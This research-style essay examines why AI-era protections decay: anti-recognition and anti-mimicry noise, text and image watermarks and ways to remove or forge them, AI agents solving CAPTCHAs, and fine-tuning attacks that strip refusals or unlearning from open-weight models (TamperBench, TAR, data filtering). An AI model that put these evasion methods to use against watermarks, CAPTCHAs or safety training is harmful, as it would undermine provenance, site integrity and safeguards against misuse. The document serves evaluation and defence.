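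These results are weaker evidence that waiting for better models defeats the tools than they may seem. MagFace appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so both tools failed against models that already existed and that the tools' makers hadn't targeted. Another experiment in the paper tests the effect of time more directly. The researchers altered pictures to fool the best image classifiers of 2015. The changes also fooled other classifiers of that period but had almost no effect on later ones. The pictures showed everyday things rather than faces, but Fawkes relies on the same kind of change.

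Developers can still design noise against any particular new model, including CLIP, but the researchers found that this does little for someone whose older photos are already published. One of the extractors was wrong every time when all of a user's photos carried noise from Fawkes 1.0, but only 6% of the time when half carried noise from the original version instead, because those older photos were enough to recognize the person.

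Most people already have photos online without protective noise, and a single one could undo most of the protection. A company could also train only on pictures posted before 2020, when no such tool was in wide use, so even perfect noise would come too late for most adults. The tests made recognition easier by using tidy photos and protecting only one user at a time. But they also counted only the system's top guess, which understates the risk, since police might accept a list of fifty names.

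### Does the noise protect artists?

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five living artists. They fine-tuned an image generator on 18 protected pictures by each artist and had it draw ten subjects in that artist's style, then did the same with unprotected pictures. Paid online workers saw the results in pairs and chose the one that looked better or came closer to the artist's style. They would pick the imitation based on protected art half the time if the protective noise had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

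Participants picked the forgery made from Glaze-protected pictures 30% of the time, although the researchers had not tried to get round the noise and had only used a common training script. Glaze's developers had used a different script in their own evaluation, which implied a figure of at most 10%. When the researchers first cleaned the pictures with ordinary image-processing tools, the best method raised the typical figure to 40% or more for all three protections. It worked about equally well for living artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). A forger can also try several methods and keep the best picture, which made the protection practically worthless for most of the artists.

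Ten artists is a small group, and protection varied a lot between them. Some of the best-protected artists were hard to imitate even without noise. The judges weren't artists, because most artists the researchers approached didn't want to help expose the weaknesses of a tool they valued. But an illustrator's customers, who might buy the imitation, usually aren't artists either.

The successful methods used only techniques that existed before the tools came out, so a competent forger could have defeated the protection on the first day, without waiting for stronger AI. The tools' developers missed this because they tested against outdated or poorly chosen attacks. Mist's developers, for example, tested it against an old, low-resolution clean-up model.

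The Glaze team confirmed part of the result. In its own tests, the strongest attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but often damaged the picture, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added that this code produced better pictures than the team's own copy of the attack. The team also released version 2.1, which resists the attack better. The researchers replied in their paper that the update doesn't help pictures protected with an earlier version.

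The two groups disagree more deeply about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to firewalls and virus scanners, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them, and expects artists to treat their pictures again as new versions appear. In 2024, Shan made the same comparison to ABC News, in *Artists are taking things into their own hands*, but agreed that such tools are "far from future-proof". The comparison fails for old work, because treating a picture again doesn't change the copy a forger has already downloaded. The Glaze team concedes on its website that a future algorithm could leave "previously protected art vulnerable", and Nightshade's page, quoted by The American Genius, describes that tool as "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time".

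The team is right that a short-lived protection can still be useful. Many people who imitate a style are hobbyists who may give up at the first disappointing result, and the team mainly hopes to protect artists until legal protections are in place. The noise does little harm if the artist was going to publish the picture anyway. It does harm if she relies on it and publishes something she would otherwise have kept back, a danger that Hönig and colleagues stress.

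Later attacks need less skill. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that anyone can run the protection tools. The researchers ran them on many pictures and used the results to train a model to recognize the noise. It recognized 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade, raised no false alarms on untreated ones, and could then remove the noise. A single model also recognized noise from several tools. The Glaze team keeps its code secret to make this kind of attack harder, but LightShed requires only examples of the tool's output. The University of Cambridge quotes Foerster's conclusion that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without their consent.

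Removing protective noise may no longer require special preparation. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image-editing models can do it, and predicts that the threat will grow as those models improve. Many people already use such models for ordinary editing, so a forger might remove the noise without knowing it was there.

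An artist or a photo agency can test a tool before relying on it:

- Fine-tune the newest available generator on protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures, with a standard script that the tool's makers didn't write, and have people compare the results without knowing which is which. Repeat this after running the protected pictures through a current image editor.
- Test each artist separately, and include the untreated pictures that are already online, since a forger will.
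- Take a version of the tool from two years ago and try it against today's models. How much protection it has lost is a better guide to the next two years than a good score for the current version.

### A watermark made of word choices

A text watermark has to survive copying and pasting, so it can't depend on the file. The best-known published method, the green-list method, hides it in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each choice it gives every possible token a probability. A secret key and the preceding token together determine a random-looking division of the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the model slightly raises the probabilities of the green ones. Readers don't notice, because a suitable green word is usually available. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green tokens.

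Suppose a text has T tokens, of which g are green, and each green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary. Someone who writes without knowing the key will hit green about γT times by chance. The detector measures how far the text departs from this:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure. With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, chance alone gives about 100 green tokens, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. A text with 140 green tokens has z = 40/7.1, or about 5.7. Fewer than one unmarked text in ten million would score that high. If somebody then rewords the text until only 112 green tokens remain, z falls to 12/7.1, or about 1.7, and roughly one unmarked text in twenty scores as high.

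A school that checked 10,000 honest essays of this length with a threshold of 1.7 would wrongly accuse about 500 students. With a threshold of 4 it would probably accuse nobody, but it would miss the reworded text. Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, because z grows with the square root of the length if the share of green tokens stays the same.

| Share of green tokens (γ = 0.5) | z for 50 tokens | z for 200 tokens | z for 1,000 tokens |
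|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| 56% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

Rewording that hides a watermark in a short letter may still leave it detectable in a long report. A watermark in a 50-token e-mail is hard to detect even if nobody has edited the text.

Anthropic began to use a watermark of this general kind in August 2026. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Claude models launched since 2 August mark their text in every country where Anthropic offers them, and that the company planned to extend this to older models. An AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic To Add Invisible Watermark To Text Processed by Claude* (2026), adds that the mark survives cutting and pasting. Anthropic describes the mark as a secret statistical pattern in word choice, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags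 Its Limitations*. The pattern survives some editing but may fail on short or factual passages. Short passages contain few words to count, and factual ones leave the model little choice of words. For example, it has to name Paris as the capital of France whether "Paris" is green or red.

Some users worried that the mark would make Claude write worse. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject this, and some published schemes choose words so that, averaged over all possible keys, marked text is no different from unmarked text. A more serious limitation is that the marks can also appear on human writing that Claude has only edited, as Southern (2026) points out in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. A positive test therefore shows that Claude handled the text but doesn't establish whether the ideas were Claude's.

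### Watermarks in images

An image has more room for a hidden signal than a text does, because a program can slightly change millions of pixels. Some schemes add the signal to a finished image, while others build it in as the generator produces the image.

For images, SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark for the output of Google's models, uses one neural network to add a faint pattern and another to detect it. The developers train the two networks together on cropped, compressed or recoloured pictures so that the pattern survives these changes. The pattern covers the whole picture, so part of the picture can be enough for detection. As with text, the detector's result is probabilistic, and somebody has to choose a threshold. A pattern trained to survive cropping and compression won't necessarily survive when a model redraws the picture, especially a model that didn't exist when the developers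 trained the pattern.

### Why a determined attacker can remove any watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as copying or light editing. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

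1. The attacker can judge quality. Given a prompt and an answer, they can tell whether the answer is as good as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

To remove a watermark, an attacker makes a small change to the marked text, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats this many times. Eventually the text is still a good answer, but its wording no longer depends on the original. Most good answers carry no mark, because a detector that flagged a large share of them would often flag the work of innocent writers. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked answers, the attacker's final text will pass about 99% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which scheme the provider uses.

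An attacker who wants a good grade for an essay can change its argument, as long as the new essay deserves the same grade. This gives the attacker much more freedom than paraphrasing, which has to preserve the meaning and often leaves recognizable phrases intact.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks in news articles written by Llama 2, an open model. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant of it, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a different kind of scheme. GPT-4's comparisons favored the original texts by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. These comparisons covered only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark, so they don't show how much quality the difficult cases would have lost. The same approach also removed watermarks from images.

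Both assumptions become easier to meet as models improve. Judging an answer is usually no harder than producing one, so a model that can write a good essay can probably grade one too. In 2023, models graded text well but pictures and sound less well, and the researchers expected models that handle several media to close the gap. A model much weaker than the one that wrote the text can make the small changes, but a better model will preserve quality more often, so the attacker will need fewer steps.

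A thought experiment in the paper shows why more capable models favor the attacker. A provider watermarks text by choosing among many good answers, so it can't mark the response to a prompt that has only one. An attacker could therefore add exact conditions to a prompt until only one good answer remains. A weak model would fail to satisfy them, as all models did in 2023, but a model capable enough to satisfy them would have to give that one answer without a watermark.

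The theorem assumes an ideal attacker, but a real judge of quality makes mistakes. The attack also takes many steps and doesn't suit someone who must preserve a text's exact content, such as a contract. A watermark that a determined person can remove may still catch lazy cheating, keep a model's output out of the next model's training data, or trace an unaltered file. Removing a watermark is also harder than many sellers suggest. Tools marketed as removing Claude's watermark appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), but many only deleted hidden characters or file data and left the word choices unchanged. The developer of one tool admitted that its rewriting function didn't work yet.

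### What happens to old files

When a watermark fails, people lose evidence about where a file came from, either through removal or through forgery.

Suppose that in 2031 an archivist finds two pictures of a flood, both supposedly from 2026, and only one carries an image generator's watermark. If people have learned to remove the watermark but not to forge it, the marked picture is certainly generated, but the unmarked one could be real or generated. If they have learned to forge it but not to remove it, the unmarked picture can't have come from that generator, but the marked one might be a real photograph that somebody wanted to discredit, such as an official who had neglected the flood defences. If they can do both, the watermark isn't evidence about either picture.

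Removing a watermark affects only the attacker's copies, so someone who saved the picture in 2026 still has a marked copy. Forgery does wider damage because it casts doubt on every old file with the same mark, including files that no forger has touched. A detector can't tell whether somebody added the mark in 2026 or in 2031. The provider can change the key for new pictures, but it still needs the old key to check old ones, and a forgery made for that key will pass.

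A forger may not need to steal the key. Zhang and colleagues mention an attack on image watermarks that trains a substitute detector on many marked and unmarked samples. Marked images are widely available online, so anyone can collect them now and wait for a better way to learn the pattern. To forge a text watermark, it may be enough to have a chatbot edit a genuine document, if the chatbot marks the edited version.

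An archive can gain some protection by testing its files while the mark is still reliable and storing the dated result with a tamper-evident copy of each file. In 2031, archivists could then rely on a test from 2026, when nobody could yet forge the mark.

### Signed records and stored copies

C2PA, an open standard named after the industry coalition that maintains it, shows where a file came from by attaching a record instead of a watermark. The record lists the camera or program that made the file and any later edits. It also contains a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the content. The maker then signs the record digitally. Uko (2026) reports in *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* that Anthropic uses signed records of this kind alongside its watermark.

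A valid signature is much firmer evidence than a z-score, and anyone can check it. A camera maker can also use one to vouch for a real photograph, which is useful when generated pictures are common. But the record is easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't include it and many websites delete it on upload, so a missing record means very little. The signatures can also become less secure over time. C2PA allows methods based on RSA and elliptic curves, which may be among those affected by the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026.

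A model's provider can instead keep a copy, or a compact fingerprint, of everything the model produces and compare suspicious files with this store. This method doesn't rely on a watermark that a forger could remove from the file. The provider can also apply better matching methods to the whole store years later, so later advances in matching help the defender. If a forger reworded a text in 2026, it would become detectable in 2030 if a new method could recognize reworded texts.

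A leak of the store would expose what millions of people asked for. Fingerprints reduce this risk, but a stronger model may be able to recover some information from them. The method also can't cover a model whose weights are public, because its developer never sees what other people make with it.

| | Watermark | Signed record | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the evidence | Takes thorough rewriting or redrawing | Easy | Impossible from outside, though a heavily changed file may not match |
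| Forging it | Takes the key, knowledge of the pattern, or a model that marks what it edits | Takes the signing key or a broken signature method | Takes access to the store, or a model that will repeat a real text |
| Improving it for old files | Impossible | Possible only while the old signature still counts | Possible at any time |
| Who can check | Anyone with the detector | Anyone | The provider, or whoever it lets search |

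These methods fail in different ways, so a provider benefits from combining them. A picture that has lost its signed record in a screenshot may still carry a watermark, and if it has lost both, the provider may still find a match for it in the store.

### The EU's marking duties

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires many providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed penalties for high-risk systems. The postponement came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the European Parliament adopted in June. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the package also gave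 systems on the market before 2 August another four months to comply.

That period ended on 2 December 2026. Older systems must now mark their output too, and providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Anthropic has also signed the EU's code of practice on marking. None of this applies to unmarked text and images generated earlier, so an unmarked file from 2025 could have been made by a person or by AI.

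Ball's main objection is that most people have no access to a detector, so a marked picture in a group chat looks to them like any other. Anthropic hadn't published its detection tools when Southern wrote in August 2026. Publishing a detector is risky because an attacker can use it to keep changing a file until the mark disappears. But without one, outsiders can't verify how reliable the mark is, or check the claims of tools that promised to remove it. A provider could let people submit files to a service that limits the number of queries, though this only slows an attacker down.

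A provider that has to mark its output can at least test how reliable the mark is as evidence. It should measure false alarms on human writing from before the model existed, including writing by second-language speakers, and report detection rates separately for short, factual and edited texts. Independent testers should then try to remove and forge the mark, using the strongest models available and more access than an outsider would have. The provider should keep a set of marked files and repeat these attacks on them whenever a much better model appears. If the attacks begin to succeed, it should announce the date from which the mark no longer counts as evidence, so that courts and newspapers know which earlier checks they can still trust.

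## CAPTCHAs as a protection that can be replaced

A CAPTCHA only has to work for the minute or two in which a visitor is trying to get in, whereas a watermark has to work for as long as anyone relies on the file. Websites put CAPTCHAs ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") in front of sign-up forms, logins, comment boxes and checkouts. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic, in that the task should be easy for a person but expensive to automate, so that nobody can open accounts or copy pages by the thousand.

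A program built in 2027 may be able to solve a CAPTCHA saved in 2024, but no site will accept the answer because the session will have expired. A CAPTCHA can therefore fail completely without undoing the protection it gave before, although any fake accounts it let in will remain after the site installs a better test.

### From distorted text to a hidden score

The first CAPTCHAs showed warped letters, and sites moved on to pictures when programs learned to read them. The most widely used service is Google's reCAPTCHA, whose second version came out in 2014. The visitor ticks a box, and if the result is inconclusive, Google's system shows a grid of photographs and asks for every one that contains, say, a bus. Researchers had beaten image puzzles four years before version 2 came out, according to *Dazed & Confused* (2023). Version 3 normally shows no puzzle. It gives each visitor a score between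 0 (probably a program) and 1 (probably a person), based on their behaviour, and the site decides what score is good enough.

Changing the test helped for a while. In 2016 a program solved about 71% of Google's image puzzles. Google then updated the puzzles, and *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) found that the earlier methods did poorly on the new ones. The paper's own program solved 83% of them, in about 20 seconds each.

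*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a program that passed reCAPTCHAv2 100% of the time, using a small, freely available image model further trained on about 14,000 labelled pictures. The model's best guess at what a picture showed was right only 82% of the time, but a visitor who fails one puzzle usually gets another. The program needed about as many puzzles to pass as people did.

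Plesner and colleagues found evidence that Google's system relies heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history, which mattered more than the picture puzzles. When their program used the same internet address for every run, it passed 20 times, then faced about 200 puzzles on the next run without passing. The researchers avoided this by changing the address each time.

### General agents

The ETH program could recognize only 13 kinds of object, whereas a general AI agent can attempt any puzzle that appears on its screen. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of puzzle, and all of them scored far below the 93.3% that people achieved. By February 2026, leading models could solve one of those types 80 to 90% of the time, according to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In that puzzle, the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line.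 In June, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on ten types, and 62% on harder versions of five of them.

Attackers can beat the old image grids without a leading model. In *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026), two free models on an ordinary laptop got only 58% of one kind of grid and 43.5% of another exactly right, yet they passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%). Google accepts some imperfect answers, but the main reason for the high pass rate is that the program could try up to 20 puzzles per session. If each attempt independently has a 43.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.435)<sup>5</sup>, or about 94%.

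Sivakorn and Gottlieb also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, written instructions and let it solve puzzles by looking at them. It got 95.5% of the easier grids right, but took an average of 38 seconds on those and 84 seconds on the harder kind. Sessions expire after about two minutes, so it sometimes ran out of time. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a similar case in which a stronger Claude model, to which Anthropic restricts access, went over a simple odd-one-out puzzle repeatedly until the puzzle expired.

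### Whether visual puzzles still have room

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle, such as counting holes, following moving objects and dragging jigsaw pieces into place. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, and the best agent solved 5.9%. The gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only types on which one of Google's faster models failed more than 70% of the time. But other tests from 2026 also found a large gap. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), people scored 96.1% on visual tasks such as counting connected shapes, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

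*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) seems at first to support visual puzzles too. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, chosen because some model had recently got them wrong. Across 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed.

That percentage describes the kind of error, though, and the best models made few errors of any kind. The top five answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, so a site that used such questions as its CAPTCHA would turn away a larger share of people than of programs using these models.

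Kelly and colleagues mainly worry about consistency, because a model that is usually right may still fail when it has to be right every time. A site could try to exploit this by requiring five correct answers in a row. If the attempts are independent, a person who is right 90.8% of the time passes with probability 0.908<sup>5</sup>, or about 62%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is right 97.8% of the time and passes with probability 0.978<sup>5</sup>, or about 89%. The attacker can also retry after failing.

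Visual puzzles have one advantage, which is that attackers gain little by giving their models more time to reason. Extra time improved one Google model's consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only 3 points on visual ones. An attacker whose model can't see the answer therefore has to wait for a better model. Some visual questions are still hard for current systems. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), also from November, the best of eight models answered 65.6% of the questions correctly within three tries. So a site can probably still design a visual puzzle that stops most agents, especially one with motion or dragging. Judging by how quickly agents caught up after May 2025, it should expect to replace that puzzle within months.

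Attackers can adapt to replacements as well. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) simulated a site that adds noise to its pictures to fool a solver's fast image detector. The noise cut the detector's accuracy from 83% to zero. But the solver also had a slower, more general model that could still recognize most of the pictures, and the detector learned from that model's answers. The simulated site changed the noise every month for a year, and the solver recovered every time. The simulation tested only new noise on familiar puzzles. A new kind of puzzle might stay effective longer, but it takes more work to design, and real visitors have to learn it.

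### Records that the test let in

Replacing a CAPTCHA with a better one does not affect the accounts, votes, reviews and survey answers that a site accepted using the old one. Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 programs try to answer an online survey, and 900 of the people pass its CAPTCHA.

| Share of programs that pass | False answers accepted | False answers as a share of all those accepted |
|---|---|---|
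| 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 500 | 36% |
| 93% | 930 | 51% |

In the last row, the test no longer filters out programs, because they pass about as often as people. The real share could be higher or lower, depending on how many programs try, and more will try if each completed survey pays two dollars.

A new CAPTCHA solver doesn't cast doubt on old records in the way that forging a watermark casts doubt on old files. If a site's dates are reliable, nobody can use a 2026 solver to add a vote to a poll that closed in 2015. Doubt should start from the date when programs could first pass that particular test at a reasonable cost. That date is no later than the first published attack, and it may be earlier because somebody may already have had a private solver.

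The published record suggests that, from 2016, there was reason to doubt that a user who passed Google's image grids was a person. The evidence did not weaken steadily, because a pass soon after Google's update was stronger evidence than one just before it. By 2024, a pass on the image puzzles alone was very weak evidence of a person, and by September 2026 anyone with a laptop could get one for free. Even earlier passes were never proof, because some businesses pay people to solve puzzles for programs.

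Whether to trust data collected behind a CAPTCHA depends on both its date and whether anyone had a reason to cheat. A free newsletter's subscriber list from 2025 is probably mostly genuine, but a survey from the same year that paid its respondents and used an image grid as its only check is not safe to rely on. A researcher using such a survey can repeat the analysis without the answers from after the chosen date. If the result changes, the researcher needs other evidence that people wrote the later answers. For reviews and votes, a site can look for sudden jumps in new accounts and for groups of accounts that always act together.

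False accounts can also become more useful with age. According to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, Google's system considers an account's age, browsing history and earlier CAPTCHA results, and a trusted user may skip the puzzle. An account opened by a program in 2024 could therefore avoid the better test of 2027. To prevent this, a site has to recheck old accounts as well as check new ones. It should ask for further evidence before deleting an account, since some owners will be real people. Google expanded its text-message checks in November 2026 to prevent mistaken automatic bans (Dent, 2026, *Google is expanding SMS verification to prevent automated account bans*).

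Copied pages, such as forum posts that might identify their authors, are beyond any such repair.

### What could take the place of the puzzle

Some alternatives, such as device attestation, don't depend on a task that is hard for programs. A phone or computer uses a secret key in a protected chip to sign a statement that the device is genuine and runs approved software, and the site checks the signature. Google began to move reCAPTCHA in this direction in 2026, with a check that asks visitors to scan a QR code with their phone (Qué!'s *Adiós a los semáforos* (2026)). To pass, Android phones need a recent version of Google Play Services, a package of Google's own software (Holwerda (2026), in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*). The check can therefore shut out people who use independent versions of Android, many of them for privacy, an objection Doctorow (2026) raises in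 *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*. It also proves only that somebody has an approved phone, and an attacker can buy many phones.

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has not received one before. An issuer might establish this from a passport, an iris scan or a meeting in person. With suitable cryptography, the holder gets only one pseudonym per site and a different one on each, so nobody can open two accounts on one site and sites can't match their users with each other's. This is the only one of these methods that aims at one vote per person. It fails if people rent out their credentials or if the issuer is careless. If the issuer stores iris scans, a thief could also copy and keep them, and nobody can replace their irises.

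Payment and rate limits work without distinguishing people from programs. A charge of five cents per account costs an honest user almost nothing, but 10,000 accounts cost $500. A rate limit caps the number of actions from one address, phone number or account. In the ETH experiment, the limit stopped the program when it used one address but not when the address kept changing.

| Check | What it rests on | How an attacker can still get in | Cost to privacy | Who may be shut out |
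|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural score | Habits that programs imitate badly | Copy human behaviour or use an old account | High, because the checker needs browsing data | People who block tracking |
| Device attestation | A key in the device and trust in its maker | Buy or hijack approved devices | Moderate, and higher if sites can recognize the device | People with old or independent systems |
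| Proof of personhood | The issuer's check for duplicates | Rent or steal credentials | Low at the site, but possibly high at the issuer | People without papers, or who refuse a scan |
| Payment | A price above what the abuse earns | Pay, if the abuse is profitable enough | Moderate, unless the payment is anonymous | People with no money or card to spare |
| Rate limit | Scarcity of whatever the site counts | Obtain many addresses or numbers | Low to moderate, because the site must recognize repeat visitors | People who share an address |

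Behavioural checks are the most vulnerable to better AI. When Song and colleagues checked the clicks and drags as well as the answer, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% on the eight CAPTCHA types concerned, and the best agent scored 45%. But those agents had little reason to practise moving like a person, and the ETH program already drew curved mouse paths to imitate human movement. Payment and rate limits should last longer because a more capable program still has to pay or find another address. They suit sites that mainly need to limit bulk copying, but a vote needs something closer to proof of personhood because a rich campaign could buy more accounts.

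Each of these checks shuts out some honest people, so sites offer an alternative, often an old puzzle. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA can fall back on the image grids that free models now solve. Google is also testing a check that analyses hand gestures in front of a webcam. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that visitors who can't perform the gestures get visual and audio puzzles instead. An attacker will choose that route. A site that keeps such an alternative should set a strict rate limit on it and record which check each account or vote passed, and when. When attackers defeat one of the checks, the site can then find the accounts and votes that relied on it without treating all its users as suspects.

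## Testing model weights before they are published

A website can replace a beaten CAPTCHA within days, but a developer can't replace a model that people have already downloaded. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, users can only send requests to the model. The developer can look for signs of misuse, block an account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it gives up all of these controls when it publishes the weights.

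Licences do little to prevent misuse. TechInformed reports that the licence for Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement but sets no such condition on internal use. Someone planning a crime would ignore the licence. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

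Any protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves. Developers use three main kinds:

- Trained refusals: the model has the dangerous knowledge but has learned to decline requests for it.
- Unlearning: the developer trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has.
- Data filtering: the developer removes dangerous material from the training text, so that the model never learns it.

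An attacker who has the weights can try to undo all three protections by fine-tuning. At each step, a program shows the model a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights. Researchers usually measure a protection by the number of steps, or tokens of text, needed to undo it.

### Refusals

Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict a huge amount of text. Refusal training comes later and mainly changes how they respond. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the view that such training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. An attacker only has to train the model to answer, not teach it chemistry or biology, and a few examples can be enough.

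*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of which had extra defences against retraining. The researchers tried nine kinds of attack and searched for the best settings for each. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities poses little threat. The most effective attack on each model raised its score above 0.74. These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (individual weights), but two larger ones reached 0.86 and 0.93 after training on only 64 examples.

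Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals too, so a company that adapts a model to its business may accidentally damage the safeguards. People also share versions of open models with the refusals already removed. A pilot test described in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, found almost no guardrails left in such models.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

RMU, a widely used unlearning method, scrambles the model's internal representation of a topic and is designed to leave other topics intact. The model then does badly on questions about the topic, but the knowledge is easy to bring back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that a related method quickly stopped working when they trained the model on encyclopedia text. The text was unrelated to the suppressed topic, so the model must still have had most of the knowledge.

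Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for such attacks. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats three steps:

1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model on the dangerous topic, for 64 steps.
2. Measure how much the copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.

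The choice of goal in the third step mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded a large error in the copy, the model learned to make the error jump in the attacker's first few steps and soon shrink again. When they instead rewarded uncertainty in the copy's answers, the model eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

They then attacked the finished model in 26 ways, using 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. The table gives the biology results. The questions are harmless stand-ins for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and guessing scores 25%.

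| Model | Dangerous topic, before attack | Dangerous topic, average after attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU, another unlearning method | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR clearly did better than unlearning alone, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly 13 percentage points. A version for refusals helped less. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

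O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies by other teams in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. When Hossain and colleagues tested a published TAR model, it scored 18% on their general knowledge test, compared with about 45% without TAR, and the best attack still got harmful answers from it. They also cite a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent attackers need only several hundred to break them.

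Like Fawkes, TAR has to work against methods that attackers invent after the release. Even in the original tests, it did worse against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not included in its training.

### Filtering the training data

An attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never learned, so they have to teach it to the model. To test how much harder this is, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They made a list of technical terms from papers on risky biology and removed from the training data every document that contained at least two of them. These documents made up 8 to 9% of the total. In another version, they used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

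The filtered models had much less knowledge of the risky topics than the unfiltered model but did as well on general tests. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. This was more than ten times the retraining that defeats methods applied after pretraining, yet the models were still substantially resistant to relearning the material. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge.

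This obstacle is small in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost $136 if a chip rents for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get, and note that the harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. The work needed to produce such text is a protection, but stronger models may reduce it. OpenAI has already used one of its models to write part of the training data for a deliberately dangerous version of another.

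Two studies that used medicine as a harmless stand-in had mixed results on how well filtering will work as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the factor was only about 30, because documents on other subjects also contain bits of medicine. Both factors grew with model size.

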